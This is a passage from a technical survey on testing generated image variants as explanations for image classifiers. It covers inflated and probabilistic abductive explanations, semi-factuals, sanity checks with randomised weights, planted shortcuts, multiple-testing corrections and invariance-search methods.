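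Inpainters often add unwanted objects when they are supposed to draw only background. *Aligned Stable Inpainting* tries to prevent this with a masked autoencoder, a network that fills a hole with something close to the average of all plausible fills. An object appears in that average only if the surroundings strongly imply one. The average is blurry, so the method uses it to guide a diffusion model, which supplies the detail. This should work well for a box surrounded by tablecloth, but not if half a floret sticks out of the box. Someone still has to check the background refills for objects before counting them.

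The reverse control keeps the region and replaces the surroundings. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* allows this by filling the surroundings with another image instead of the usual blank pixels. Under its strictest definition, a region is sufficient only if it produces the class on every background in a chosen set. The seal study is a practical example, although its detector succeeded in about 94% of the new settings and so would fail that requirement. For most purposes, the share of backgrounds on which the classifier still predicts the class is more useful than a yes-or-no result.

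Together, the two controls distinguish four cases:

| After object-free refills | After new surroundings | Likely reason for the original class |
|---|---|---|
| Class mostly lost | Class mostly kept | The region, which is enough by itself |
| Class mostly lost | Class mostly lost | The region and the surroundings in combination |
| Class mostly kept | Class mostly kept | Either one, since each is enough |
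| Class mostly kept | Class mostly lost | The surroundings |

### An exact version for small classifiers

Researchers in logic-based explanation study a similar question for classifiers with few features, such as a person's age or the colour of a car. They prove which changes preserve the class instead of sampling changes. They start from the abductive explanation, a minimal set of features whose original values guarantee the class, whatever values the other features take.

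This is often too narrow. If a classifier's decision depends on a car being blue, we would like to know whether red would have done as well. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, therefore give each feature in the explanation a set of allowed values:

for every input x: if xⱼ ∈ Eⱼ for all features j in the explanation, then κ(x) = c

Here κ is the classifier and c is the original class. Each set Eⱼ contains the feature's original value, and adding any other value to the set would break the guarantee.

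Their small example is a classifier that predicts accident risk from a driver's age group and the colour of the car. It assigns adults to "no risk" whatever they drive. Juniors and seniors are a risk if the car is red, blue, green or black, but not if it is silver or white. The driver in question is a junior with a red car, and the prediction is "risk". The algorithm widens the explanation one value at a time:

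1. Start with the original values, junior and red.
2. Try adding "adult" to the age groups. An adult in a red car is no risk, so leave it out.
3. Try "senior". A senior in a red car is a risk, so add it.
4. Try the other colours for both juniors and seniors. Blue, green and black preserve the prediction, while silver and white don't.

The inflated explanation is that any junior or senior in a red, blue, green or black car is a risk. (The paper's preview of this example omits black, but the classifier's rules include it.) In the variant method's terms, the red car is the original region, the blue, green and black cars are kept variants, and the silver and white ones are rejected. Unlike the variant method, the inflated explanation gives a complete list.

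Sampling does not test every possible variant. Even if all 64 sampled variants keep the class, the 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate extends down to about 94%, so one variant in twenty could still change the class. Content that the generator never produces also remains untested.

In return, sampling works for images. Izza and colleagues tested their algorithm on random forests (combinations of many decision trees) with 4 to 64 features. It took about 7 seconds on average and 144 seconds at most. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 colour values, and the classifier is usually a neural network. Exact methods don't scale to neural networks in practice. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) computes the limits of each range directly instead of approaching them in small steps. This saves work, but each limit still requires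 solving an exact optimisation problem.

Sampling also captures joint changes, which an inflated explanation can miss because it gives each feature a separate range. In another example from Izza and colleagues, a student's score is either a weighted average (30% quiz, 60% exam and 10% homework) or the mark for an optional project, whichever is higher. A score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. For a student with 5 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 in the homework and 8 for the project, the inflated explanation allows quiz marks from 0 to 6.6 and project marks from 7 to 8.8. It has to exclude a quiz mark of 9, because a student with that mark and full marks in the exam and homework would get an A. But a student with 9 in the quiz, 5 in the exam and homework, and 8 for the project still gets a B. A generator changes thousands of pixels together, and most of the interesting variants are combinations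 of this kind.

An exact guarantee can be too strong for images because it covers every combination of pixel values, and nearly all of these are noise. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) addresses a similar problem for ordinary features by considering only combinations that satisfy known constraints. Nobody can write down such constraints for images, so the generator has to replace them.

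### Accepting less than a guarantee

Some of the logic-based work has also moved from guarantees to probabilities, mainly because exact explanations tend to be long. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, fix a set S of features at their original values and require only that the class survives with a probability of at least δ:

Pr( κ(x) = c | x agrees with the original on S ) ≥ δ

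They illustrate this with a decision tree that has three features. Fixing the first and third guarantees the class, since all four possible values of the second preserve it. With only the third fixed, 15 of the 16 possible inputs (93.75%) keep the class, so that feature alone is enough if δ is 0.93.

The acceptance rate is a sampled estimate of the same kind of probability, with the surroundings as the fixed features. Izza, Huang and colleagues assume that the free features are independent and that all their values are equally likely, which would turn the salient region into coloured noise. The variant method instead samples the region from the generator's distribution.

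Oddly, fixing more of the input can make the class less likely to stay the same, and this is also true for images. For example, a classifier might predict "broccoli" unless the image contains a fork and no floret. Suppose the original photograph contains a fork and a floret. If we vary both freely, three of the four combinations give "broccoli", but if we keep the fork and vary only the floret, just one of two does. A smaller box leaves more of the original in place, which will usually, but not necessarily, raise the acceptance rate, as it did in the lynx test.

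Finding the smallest set of features that reaches δ is extremely hard in general. Izza, Huang and colleagues make it manageable for decision trees and a few other simple classifiers by starting with all features and removing one at a time while the probability stays at least δ. The task is easier with generated variants because the saliency map already defines the region, so the user only has to estimate the probability.

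### How confident the classifier stays

A classifier can assign two inputs the same class with different confidence. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) gives the example of two irises with identical petals. An abductive explanation based on the petals guarantees that the classifier predicts *Iris setosa* for both, but the classifier gives the first flower a 2% probability of being another species and the second 49%.

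They therefore compute the lowest confidence the classifier can have in any input an explanation covers, called the minimum confidence threshold. It corresponds to the smallest possible score for the positive class and the largest for the negative class, where a lower score means more confidence. In one example, an explanation allows scores of −5 and −3 for a flower in the negative class. The worst case is −3, which gives a confidence of 95.26%. A confidence-aware explanation must keep the minimum confidence above a level the user chooses.

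Chagas and colleagues tested this on boosted trees, another way of combining decision trees, with four collections of tabular data. Ordinary explanations often guaranteed very little. For emails in the positive class of a spam collection with 57 features, the classifier's average confidence was 0.92, but the explanations guaranteed only 0.52 on average. Requiring the worst-case score, before conversion to a probability, to be at least half the original raised the average guarantee to 0.83. The average explanation grew by about a third, from 13.25 to 17.45 features. The paper describes such increases as modest, which is fair relative to all 57 features. In 1% to 34% of cases, depending on the data and the class, a different explanation of the same length gave a better guarantee.

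A high mean score among the kept generated variants can likewise hide some that barely passed. In the table of six, the four variants in which broccoli ranks first have a mean score of 0.54, but the lowest is 0.28. The lowest score in a sample doesn't guarantee that other variants won't score lower, and it tends to fall as the sample grows. The score that 90% of the kept variants exceed is steadier.

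*Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) gives an exact treatment of a two-sided margin for linear classifiers that decline to decide when the score lies in a middle interval. To explain why a classifier declined, it looks for the smallest set of features whose values keep the score in that interval, whatever values the other features take. This suggests putting near-tied variants such as D in a separate undecided group instead of counting them as kept or rejected.

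### Semi-factuals and counterfactuals

A kept variant is a type of semi-factual, a changed input that receives the same class. For example, the classifier would still have predicted broccoli even if the floret had been darker. A rejected variant is a counterfactual, because the change gave it a different class. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) notes that semi-factuals have no generally accepted formal definition. Its formulation has to balance changing the input as much as possible without changing the outcome against changing few features, so that people can follow the explanation. It also requires the changed input to be plausible.

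By this standard, many kept variants are poor semi-factuals, especially near-copies of the original floret. The box limits how much of the image changes, and the generator helps keep the variants plausible, but how much a variant differs from the original is left to chance. A user who can show only a few kept variants should therefore prefer those that differ most from the original, and say that they are a selection.

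*Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) reviews several ways of finding good semi-factuals. One moves step by step from the original input towards another class and takes the last version that still has the original class. With a generator that uses latent codes, a user could similarly blend the codes of a kept and a rejected variant. Suppose the blend changes in steps of 10%, and the classifier still predicts the original class when the rejected variant's share is 60%, but not when it is 70%. The pictures at 60% and 70% show a small change that crosses the class boundary. Each blended picture still has to fit the surroundings. The original class may also return further along, so it makes sense to test the whole path.

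Rejected variants are worth saving, along with their new classes, because they can be compared with the kept ones. Most are weak counterfactuals by themselves, since a counterfactual normally changes as little as possible, while a refill may change the floret's colour, shape and texture together. But if a kept variant and a rejected one differ mainly in colour, we learn more from comparing them than from either picture alone.

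## Checking that the variants can be trusted

A set of kept variants can look convincing and still be misleading, because a seam may lower the scores, most of the refills may be copies of the original, or a recurring patch may come from the generator. The checks that take the least work come first, because if one fails, there is no point in running the later ones.

### Artefacts

Cutting and pasting may change the classifier's score regardless of the new content. To check for this, the user can put the original region through every step that a refill goes through, paste it back and run the classifier. With Stable Diffusion, this means compressing and decompressing the photograph. In the lynx test, it would have meant shrinking and enlarging it. The content is still the original, so any change in the score comes from the processing.

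Suppose the photograph has a broccoli score of 0.62. If the re-encoded copy scores 0.60, the processing barely affects the score. But if the copy scores 0.45, a variant that also scores 0.45 seems to have lost 0.17 because of its new content, when the processing caused the whole drop. The user should then improve the processing, or at least compare the variants with the copy rather than with the photograph.

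No one appears to have published this control for generated variants, although resizing is common. Cohen and colleagues enlarged their images to 512 by 512 pixels for Stable Diffusion, then shrank them to 224 by 224 for the classifier. In the seal study, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues cut their photographs into tiles of 640 by 640 pixels and resized them to 512 by 512, also for Stable Diffusion.

Cohen and colleagues tested a related effect by deleting, blurring or averaging random pixels. They show examples where the classifier changed its prediction even though most of the content was still visible. They therefore judged each way of altering pixels by how well it separated real saliency maps from random ones. On a cat-and-dog classifier, blurring scored 0.20 and inpainting 0.69, a much wider gap than on ResNet50.

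A user of variants can apply this idea by refilling boxes of the same size in random places away from the salient region. If the classifier stops predicting the class about as often after these refills as after refills of the salient region, the processing is a likely cause.

### Realism

The most direct test of realism is to show people a variant next to an untouched photograph and ask which is which, as the X-ray study did with its one observer. If the variants are convincing, people will be right about half the time. With 100 pairs, guessing nearly always gives between 40 and 60 correct answers, so the variants clearly fail the test if people score well above 60.

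It is better to use several raters than one. Cohen and colleagues collected 656 forced choices from 22 people and measured their agreement at 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their raters compared saliency maps, but the same format would work for variants. In the seal study, experts instead inspected edited images beside the originals, and the paper gives no ratings.

An automatic measure should use a network that is independent of both the generator and the classifier. The Fréchet inception distance usually relies on features learned from ImageNet, so it may miss the same flaws as an ImageNet classifier. It also compares whole sets of images, so it can't identify a single bad variant.

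A single bad fill can lead to a wrong conclusion. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, inpainted boxes in photographs and tested whether the class score fell. Inpainting over the airship in one photograph lowered the classifier's probability for "airship" from 0.970 to 0.052. Inpainting an ordinary patch of sky lowered it from 0.970 to 0.811, and their test marked that patch as important too. The sky fill looked unrealistic, so the classifier had probably reacted to the flaw. Burns and colleagues traced many of their other odd results to poor fills.

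They suggest filtering out such fills with a separate model, for example a GAN's discriminator. The discriminator that trained with the generator would be a poor choice. Training rewards the generator for fooling it, and in the ideal case it ends up giving every picture a 0.5 probability of being real. The latent search then looks for codes that raise this discriminator's score, so the fills have already been optimized for the score the filter would use. This discriminator also wasn't trained on generated patches pasted into real photographs, so it hasn't learned to detect seams. Training a new one on real photographs and finished variants would avoid most of these problems.

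Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that a classifier's scores can vary erratically even among natural-looking images, so a realistic variant's score may reflect a quirk of the classifier. For gradient-based edits, they replace the classifier's gradient with that of a second network, trained to imitate the classifier with smoother responses. Unsteered variants are less exposed to the problem because they are generated without a search that could find these quirks, but a single kept variant is still weak evidence.

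### Variety

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues found only one earlier method for generating counterfactual images, DiME, that measured variety. It used LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares the features a trained network extracts from two images and is zero when the images are identical.

For generated variants, the user needs to know how far each variant is from the original and how far the variants are from each other, all measured inside the box. With 64 variants, there are 64 distances to the original and 2,016 between pairs of variants. The re-encoded copy gives a lower reference point, and the same part of another broccoli photograph gives an upper one.

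Suppose the copy is at a distance of 0.05 from the original and the other floret is at 0.50. A variant at 0.07 is then a near-copy. If 48 of 64 variants keep the class but 20 of those 48 are near-copies, excluding the near-copies leaves 28 of 44, and the acceptance rate falls from 75% to 64%.

Variants can also differ from the original but hardly from one another, in which case the distances between them are small. The t-scores in the lynx test couldn't show this because each compares one refilled region with the original.

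Large distances don't guarantee different content either, since two images of the same floret in different lighting may be far apart. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues deal with a similar problem by preventing each new counterfactual from altering what an earlier one changed. If one removes a person's bow tie, the next has to change something else, such as the hat. For variants, it is simpler to have a person sort them by content.

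### A second generator

Next, the user should refill the same box with a different generator and apply the same rule for keeping variants. The pictures will differ, so the user should compare the acceptance rates and the features that recur. If one generator gives 48 kept variants out of 64 and the other gives 26 out of 64, the acceptance rates differ by 34 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 18 to 50, so no single rate describes the region. The second generator should have different training data, since models trained on the same photographs may share a bias.

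A small shift in the boxes can change which ones are marked as important. Burns and colleagues moved each box diagonally by one pixel, in four directions, refilled it and repeated their test. To compare two runs, they divided the number of boxes marked as important in both by the number marked in either. The average was 0.749. If each run marks 50 boxes, the two share about 43, so about one in seven of the boxes marked in one run is missing from the other. The researchers describe this as some robustness, but not a lot. Using a different generator changes the fills far more than a one-pixel shift does.

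The seal study reports detector results for only one of its four generators, so we can't tell from it whether the others would have led to the same conclusions.

### A second classifier, and a randomised one

Running the existing variants through another classifier takes little time because it needs no new images. Two good classifiers should both recognise an obvious lynx, so agreement isn't a failure. But if they keep the same variants, the results may reflect what the pictures show more than anything peculiar to one classifier. Differences can also be informative. When Chang and colleagues applied FIDO to three classifiers that all recognised the same bird, AlexNet's map emphasised the body, while VGG's and ResNet's emphasised the head. Thakur and Fischmeister had three classifiers available but report the lynx variants only for ResNet50.

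A harder test is to replace the classifier's learned weights with random ones. If the conclusions stay the same, they don't describe anything the classifier learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) developed this test for saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised a trained network one layer at a time, starting at the output, and recomputed the map after each step. The maps from Grad-CAM and plain gradients changed, as they should. Those from guided backpropagation barely changed even when every layer was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

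Since guided backpropagation had very good deletion scores on ImageNet, a good deletion score is no substitute for this test.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained the network until it had memorised over 95% of them. The network had learned nothing useful about the classes, but the maps from guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits. Someone judging by eye could easily have accepted these maps as explanations.

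*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of a sanity check depends on the test images. On pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed, as plain backpropagation did. A failure may therefore come partly from the choice of images.

Adebayo and colleagues didn't test generated variants, but the adaptation is simple:

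1. Randomise the weights and see which class the network now assigns to the original photograph.
2. Run the existing variants through the network and keep those that stay in this class.
3. Compare the acceptance rate and the recurring features with those from the trained classifier.
4. Repeat with several sets of random weights.

The acceptance rate alone can mislead here, because an untrained network may put nearly every image in the same class, which would give a rate close to 100%. It is more useful to compare how often particular features appear in the accepted variants. If the dark patch near the lynx's mouth were just as common among the variants accepted by random networks, it would probably come from the generator or the surroundings. If it were much rarer, the trained classifier would have played a part in selecting it.

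### A planted shortcut

These checks can only expose bad conclusions. To confirm a good one, the user needs a classifier already known to rely on a particular feature. One way to make such a classifier is to train it on a set in which nearly all the broccoli photographs, and almost none of the others, have a small watermark. After training, the user adds the watermark to photographs of cauliflower. If the classifier changes its label from cauliflower to broccoli, it has learned to use the watermark as a shortcut.

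Someone who doesn't know about the watermark then applies the variant method. The salient region should include the watermark, and the classifier should no longer predict the class for most refills without one. A second classifier, trained on the same photographs without watermarks, is the control. If the person reaches the same conclusions about both classifiers, the method has failed.

If the generator's training images don't include the watermark, it won't draw one, and perhaps no variant will keep the class. We would then know that something in the region matters, but not what. The training images therefore need to include the shortcut, whether or not someone planted it.

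*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) runs similar tests on counterfactuals and shows two edits meant to change a face from "not smiling" to "smiling". One changes the mouth, while the other leaves it alone and strengthens a watermark, which suggests that the classifier relies on the watermark. The study calls the second edit a false counterfactual because the person still isn't smiling, but that edit is more useful for finding a shortcut.

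Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, used a shortcut that other researchers had already found in real data, the tendency of ImageNet classifiers to associate graffiti with freight cars. Their method describes an image by 6,144 features, changes one feature at a time, and generates the edited image. It then ranks the features by how often the edit changes the classifier's decision, counting only edits shown to have altered the intended feature.

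They applied it to a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars. The usual approach, which looks for the features most active in the images, returned "trains", which doesn't explain the decision. Their ranking recovered graffiti and also found a new shortcut, rail tracks, with 40 verified changes of class. When they retrained the classifier to rely less on the tracks, its average accuracy across combinations of class and tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, which removed about a fifth of the remaining errors.

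The recovery of graffiti is the stronger check because the correct answer was known. Only the method itself and the modest gain in accuracy support the finding about tracks. The method also edits the whole image instead of refilling a region, so its success doesn't show that generated variants can be trusted. They still need to be tested on a case with a known answer.

### Chance and many regions

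The user should repeat the procedure with new random seeds, and also recompute the saliency map if it uses random masks. Chang and colleagues tried four seeds for FIDO's maps and got similar results.

Another problem is that false results become more likely as we test more regions. If we test 20 regions that don't matter and accept a 5% risk of error for each, we expect one false result on average. The chance of at least one is 64% if the tests are independent. Burns and colleagues developed two hypothesis tests to control such errors.

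The Interpretability Randomization Test refills a region K times and compares the scores with the original score t:

p = (1 + number of refills that score at least t) / (K + 1)

If two of 64 refills score at least as high as the original, p is 3/65, or 0.046. A small p-value is evidence that the original content raised the score above what the generator's content usually gives. Refills can keep the class and still give a small p-value. If all 64 stayed in the class but scored slightly lower than the original, the acceptance rate would be 100% and p would be 1/65, or 0.015.

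In the lynx test, the kept variants probably scored about as high on average as the original. Unless ResNet50 kept only a few variants, this test would have provided little evidence that the original face mattered.

When testing several regions, Burns and colleagues add the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which keeps the false discovery rate at or below a chosen limit α. This rate is the average share of selected regions that don't matter. The correction sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank k at which the p-value is at most α · k / N, and selects the first k regions. The limit is guaranteed if the tests are independent, and for some kinds of positive dependence.

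The correction requires many refills of each region. With 64 refills, the smallest possible p-value is 1/65, so for 20 regions and a limit of 5%, the correction selects either no regions or at least seven. Selecting a single region would take 399 refills of each region.

The One-Shot Feature Test is cheaper because it refills each region only once. It relies on the idea that a refill of an unimportant region is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. The number of large rises therefore estimates how many of the large falls are due to chance. If z is the original score minus the refill's score, the test looks for the smallest threshold z* such that

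(1 + number of regions with z ≤ −z*) / (number of regions with z ≥ z*) ≤ α

and selects the regions with z ≥ z*. (The pseudocode has the first inequality the wrong way round, but the theorem is correct.) Suppose ten refills lower the score by at least 0.3 and one raises it by at least 0.3. The ratio is 2/10, so the ten regions pass at a limit of 20%.

Burns and colleagues applied this test to 50 ImageNet photographs with a limit of 20%. It selected 72 of 222 hand-chosen boxes and 50 of 169 boxes from an object detector. The test guarantees this limit only if the score differences are independent, which is doubtful for boxes in the same photograph. For dependent differences, their bound is the limit multiplied by the largest number of boxes in any photograph. With 222 boxes in 50 photographs, at least one photograph had five or more, so the bound is at least 100% and guarantees nothing.

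The tests did better in simulations with known answers. False discoveries stayed below 20% in all but one setting, where they reached 21.2%. With neural networks, the tests found about 60% to 98% of the features that mattered. But with correlated features and a model that responds only above certain thresholds, the tests found at most 2.5%. A region that fails to reach significance may therefore still matter.

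Testing a region because it looked important is also risky. Burns and colleagues warn that the luck that puts a feature at the top of a ranking also exaggerates its effect. It is better to choose the region with one set of random masks or refills and test it with a new set.

### Checklist and reporting standard

| Check | What to run | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Artefacts | Original region, re-encoded and pasted back | The score changes noticeably |
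| Realism | Raters choose between a variant and an untouched photograph | They are right well over half the time |
| Variety | LPIPS inside the box | Variants are nearly identical to the original or to one another |
| Second generator | Same box, same rule for keeping variants | Acceptance rates or recurring features differ |
| Second classifier | Same variants | Both classifiers keep the same ones, but the conclusion claims something peculiar to one |
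| Random weights | Same variants, several randomised networks | The same features recur |
| Planted shortcut | Classifiers trained with and without it | The conclusions are the same for both |
| Chance | New seeds, correction for multiple regions | The conclusions change between runs |

A published result should include enough detail for readers to repeat these checks. The lynx test shows how much can be missing:

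| Item | What to report | Lynx test |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Number and method of selection | One in detail, an unstated number of others |
| Region | Saliency method, threshold and size | Method given, threshold missing |
| Generator | Model, training data, resolution, prompts and seeds | GAN trained on 40,000 images at 64 by 64 pixels |
| Variants | Number generated and number kept | 64 generated, number kept unclear |
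| Rule for keeping variants | Top class, minimum score or margin | "Unaltered" prediction, without a definition |
| Scores | Original, re-encoded copy, and kept and rejected variants | Original and some kept variants |
| Controls | Every check run, including failures | No artefact, generator or classifier controls |

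## What the variants say about the classifier

Once the variants have passed these checks, the user can look at what the kept ones share and how they differ. Neither observation means much until the user compares the kept variants with the rejected ones.

### Features that kept variants share

Thakur and Fischmeister called the area of the dark patch on the lynx's face essential, but they described only the kept variants.

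Suppose 48 of 64 variants keep the class, and 40 of those 48 have a dark patch. The table shows two possible results for the other 16:

| | Patch common among rejected variants | Patch rare among rejected variants |
|---|---|---|
| Kept variants with the patch | 40 of 48 (83%) | 40 of 48 (83%) |
| Rejected variants with the patch | 13 of 16 (81%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Difference, with 95% interval | 2 points (−16 to 28) | 58 points (31 to 75) |
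| Acceptance rate with the patch | 40 of 53 (75%) | 40 of 44 (91%) |
| Acceptance rate without the patch | 8 of 11 (73%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

If 13 of the 16 rejected variants have the patch, we learn almost nothing about whether the classifier depends on it, because variants keep the class about as often without the patch as with it. If only 4 of them have it, variants keep the class far more often with the patch than without, so the classifier probably depends on the patch or on something that tends to appear with it. Even then, the patch isn't essential, since eight variants keep the class without it.

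The comparison needs enough rejected variants. If 62 of 64 variants keep the class, only two are rejected. Even if neither has the patch, the 95% interval for the patch's frequency among rejected variants runs up to 66%. The user can generate more variants or enlarge the box until more of them lose the class.

Someone who knows which variants kept the class may see the patch more readily in those, so it is better to hide the classifier's predictions from the person who marks the features. As with the choice of region, the user should pick candidate features from half of the variants and count them in the other half.

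A large difference can still mislead if two features tend to occur together. Suppose that, in the right-hand column of the table, we also note whether each variant has a clear muzzle outline:

| Muzzle outline | Dark patch | Variants | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Yes | 40 | 39 (98%) |
| Clear | No | 4 | 4 (100%) |
| Unclear | Yes | 4 | 1 (25%) |
| Unclear | No | 16 | 4 (25%) |

The totals are the same as before, but the patch now makes no difference. Variants with a clear outline nearly always keep the class, and most of them also happen to have the patch. With only four variants in two of the rows, real data like these would be weak evidence, so the user would still have to lighten the patch alone, as suggested for the lynx.

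### What the differences show

If the kept variants differ widely in some respect, that difference doesn't change the classifier's output, at least in this photograph. This is called an invariance. Suppose the generator fills the broccoli box with 32 green florets, 16 yellow and 16 purple, and 24, 12 and 12 of them respectively keep the class. The acceptance rate is 75% for every colour, so there is no sign that colour matters to this decision. The invariance applies to the floret only if the surroundings don't preserve the class by themselves, which the object-free refills can test.

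A narrow range among the kept variants is harder to interpret. If all the kept florets are green, the cause may be the generator rather than the classifier, as with the scarlet macaws. The rejected variants help here too, because purple florets among them would show that the generator can draw purple ones.

Even a wide range of variants can't show that we have found every invariance. Thakur and Fischmeister hoped to find rotated and inverted versions of the salient region. But each fill has to match its surroundings, and a generator will hardly ever draw an upside-down face beneath upright ears, so their variants couldn't show whether ResNet50 would accept one. Turning the original region upside down and running the classifier would test this directly.

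For future work, they planned to use a generator that takes the target class as an input, to get more realistic fills. Like a prompt that names the class, this would probably narrow the range further.

### Searching for invariances directly

Other researchers have looked for invariances by varying the whole image, rather than a chosen region, while holding part of the network's response constant. Each layer of a network turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers, called a representation. If two images have the same representation at some layer, all the layers after it produce the same outputs for both.

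Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, extended a method they had introduced in 2015 for reconstructing an image from its representation. With Φ(x) for the representation of an image x, and Φ₀ for that of the original, they look for the image that minimises

R(x) + C · ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖²

R penalises extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and C sets the weight given to the match. The search starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels for about 300 rounds. Starting from different noise produces different pictures, and their differences indicate what the representation does not preserve.

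One example shows four reconstructions made from the 1,000 numbers in a classifier's last layer, one number per ImageNet class. This standard is stricter than the variant method's, because a reconstruction should match the original image on all 1,000 numbers, while a kept variant only has to stay in the same class.

The method shares a weakness with generators. R favours smooth pictures, so smoothness in all the reconstructions may come from R and not from the network. The search can also stop before it finds a match. On 100 ImageNet photographs, Mahendran and Vedaldi report an average reconstruction error of 36.6% for HOG, an older, hand-designed representation built from edge directions. An earlier method did much worse, at 60.1%, but an error of 36.6% is still large enough that HOG may capture some of the differences between reconstructions.

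They also considered training a second network to invert the first in one pass. This would be faster, but they warn that the second network may return an average of all the images that fit, which would hide the differences they want to see.

Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, found a way to get many different images without a new search for each one. They use an invertible network, which can run exactly in both directions:

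1. Train an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it.
2. Train the invertible network to extract from this code whatever the classifier's representation z leaves undetermined. Training also makes this remainder, v, follow the distribution of ordinary random noise.
3. Keep the z of the original image and draw a new v at random.
4. Run the invertible network backwards to combine z and v into a code, and rebuild an image from it.

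In symbols, a new image is

x̄ = D( t⁻¹(v | z) )

where t is the invertible network and D is the part of the autoencoder that rebuilds images. Properties that stay the same across many samples are in z, while properties that change are ones the classifier has discarded by that layer.

Their results support the warning about averages. For images reconstructed from the output of AlexNet, an early classifier, the Fréchet inception distance was 27.4, compared with 352.6 for a network trained to invert in one pass. At a middle layer, which still determines most of the image, the two methods had similar distances (23.6 and 25.2).

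Rombach and colleagues applied the method to FaceNet, a face recognition network, drawing 250 samples for each of 100 photographs. The samples varied more at deeper layers, especially in the pose of the head, but a person's glasses remained visible at every layer. If FaceNet had discarded the information about the glasses, they would have appeared in some samples and not others, so the generator is unlikely to have added them by default.

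However, a network can carry information without using it. Rombach and colleagues therefore also swapped single properties between photographs and measured how far FaceNet's output moved. The output was particularly sensitive to gender and glasses, which suggests that FaceNet may fail to recognise people after they put glasses on.

The method needs access to the classifier's hidden layers, and it can only vary what the autoencoder preserves. For faces, the autoencoder's code had 128 numbers, so fine details could be lost before the analysis began.

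In *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) used a similar network to sort a representation into named properties, which it learns from pairs of images that share a property. On images of coloured digits, they compared an autoencoder with a classifier that only had to name the digit. They estimated that 12 of the 64 numbers in the autoencoder's representation described the digit and 19 the colour. For the classifier, the estimates were 22 and 11. As we would expect, the classifier used fewer numbers for colour, which it didn't need, although the estimates rest on a simplifying assumption about how the numbers are distributed.

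### Stretch-and-Squeeze

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, search for the most extreme changes that a network tolerates. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, pursues two goals at once:

minimise −‖a(x) − a(x₀)‖ and |u(x) − u(x₀)|

Here x₀ is a reference image, u is the raw score of one class, and a is either the pixels or the representation at a chosen layer. The image should differ from x₀ as much as possible in a, while its class score stays nearly the same. Most tests used an artificial reference image optimised to give the class a very high score.

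A generator produces the images from latent codes of 4,096 numbers. In each round, an evolutionary algorithm proposes a batch of codes, runs the classifier on the resulting images, and derives new codes from the codes of the best images. An image counts as one of the best if no other image beats it on one goal and at least matches it on the other. The search needs no gradients, so it works on a classifier that returns only scores.

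Tausani and colleagues ran the method on 77 classes of a ResNet50 trained to resist small adversarial changes, making ten images per class. The class score fell by 34% on average, and the average pixel distance from the reference was 271. With colour values between 0 and 1, that corresponds to a typical change of about 0.70 per value. When they reversed the goals to find small changes with a large effect, the score fell by 111%, to below zero, at a distance of 72.

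They call the 34% drop minor, but it might be enough for another class to overtake the original, so some of these images might fail the usual rule for keeping variants.

The search results depended on where the distance was measured. Pixel distance led mainly to changes in brightness and contrast. At a middle layer, the images differed mostly in texture and colour, and at a deep layer, in viewpoint or the number of objects. A user who ranks variants by pixel distance would likewise favour lighter and darker versions of the same floret, which is another reason to prefer a measure such as LPIPS.

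The same search could run inside a box, with the surroundings unchanged, to find the fill that differs most from the original region but keeps the class. Ordinary sampling would rarely produce such a fill. But as with DiverseFlow, the acceptance rate would have to be calculated from fills drawn by ordinary sampling.

### Three meanings of "global"

Thakur and Fischmeister wanted a "global perspective on the explanation for a target class". The word "global" can stand for claims of very different scope:

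| Scope | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| One image, with its region varied | ResNet50 still classifies this photograph as a lynx with many other faces in the box | Variants of one photograph, with controls |
| One class | ResNet50 usually looks for a dark muzzle when it recognises a lynx | Variants of many lynx photographs, with features named and counted |
| The whole classifier | ResNet50 relies more on texture than on shape | Many classes, and images that separate texture from shape |

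The lynx test can only support a claim about one image. Making 6,400 variants of the photograph instead of 64 would give a more precise answer for that photograph, but it would tell us nothing about lynxes in snow or seen from behind. A claim about the class needs a larger study, for example:

1. Choose 50 lynx photographs at random before generating any variants.
2. Use the same saliency method, threshold, generator and rule for keeping variants on all of them.
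3. Examine ten of the photographs to draw up a list of features, with a definition and examples for each.
4. Have two people mark these features in the variants of the other 40, without knowing which ones kept the class.
5. For each photograph, subtract a feature's frequency among the rejected variants from its frequency among the kept ones, and average the differences.

Variants have to be compared within each photograph because pooling them across photographs can create a difference where there is none. Suppose we make 100 variants each of two photographs. In the first, 80 variants have a dark muzzle, and 90% of variants keep the class whether or not the muzzle is dark. In the second, 20 have a dark muzzle, and 20% keep the class either way. A dark muzzle makes no difference in either photograph, but in the pooled set, 76% of the variants with one keep the class, compared with 34% of those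 without.

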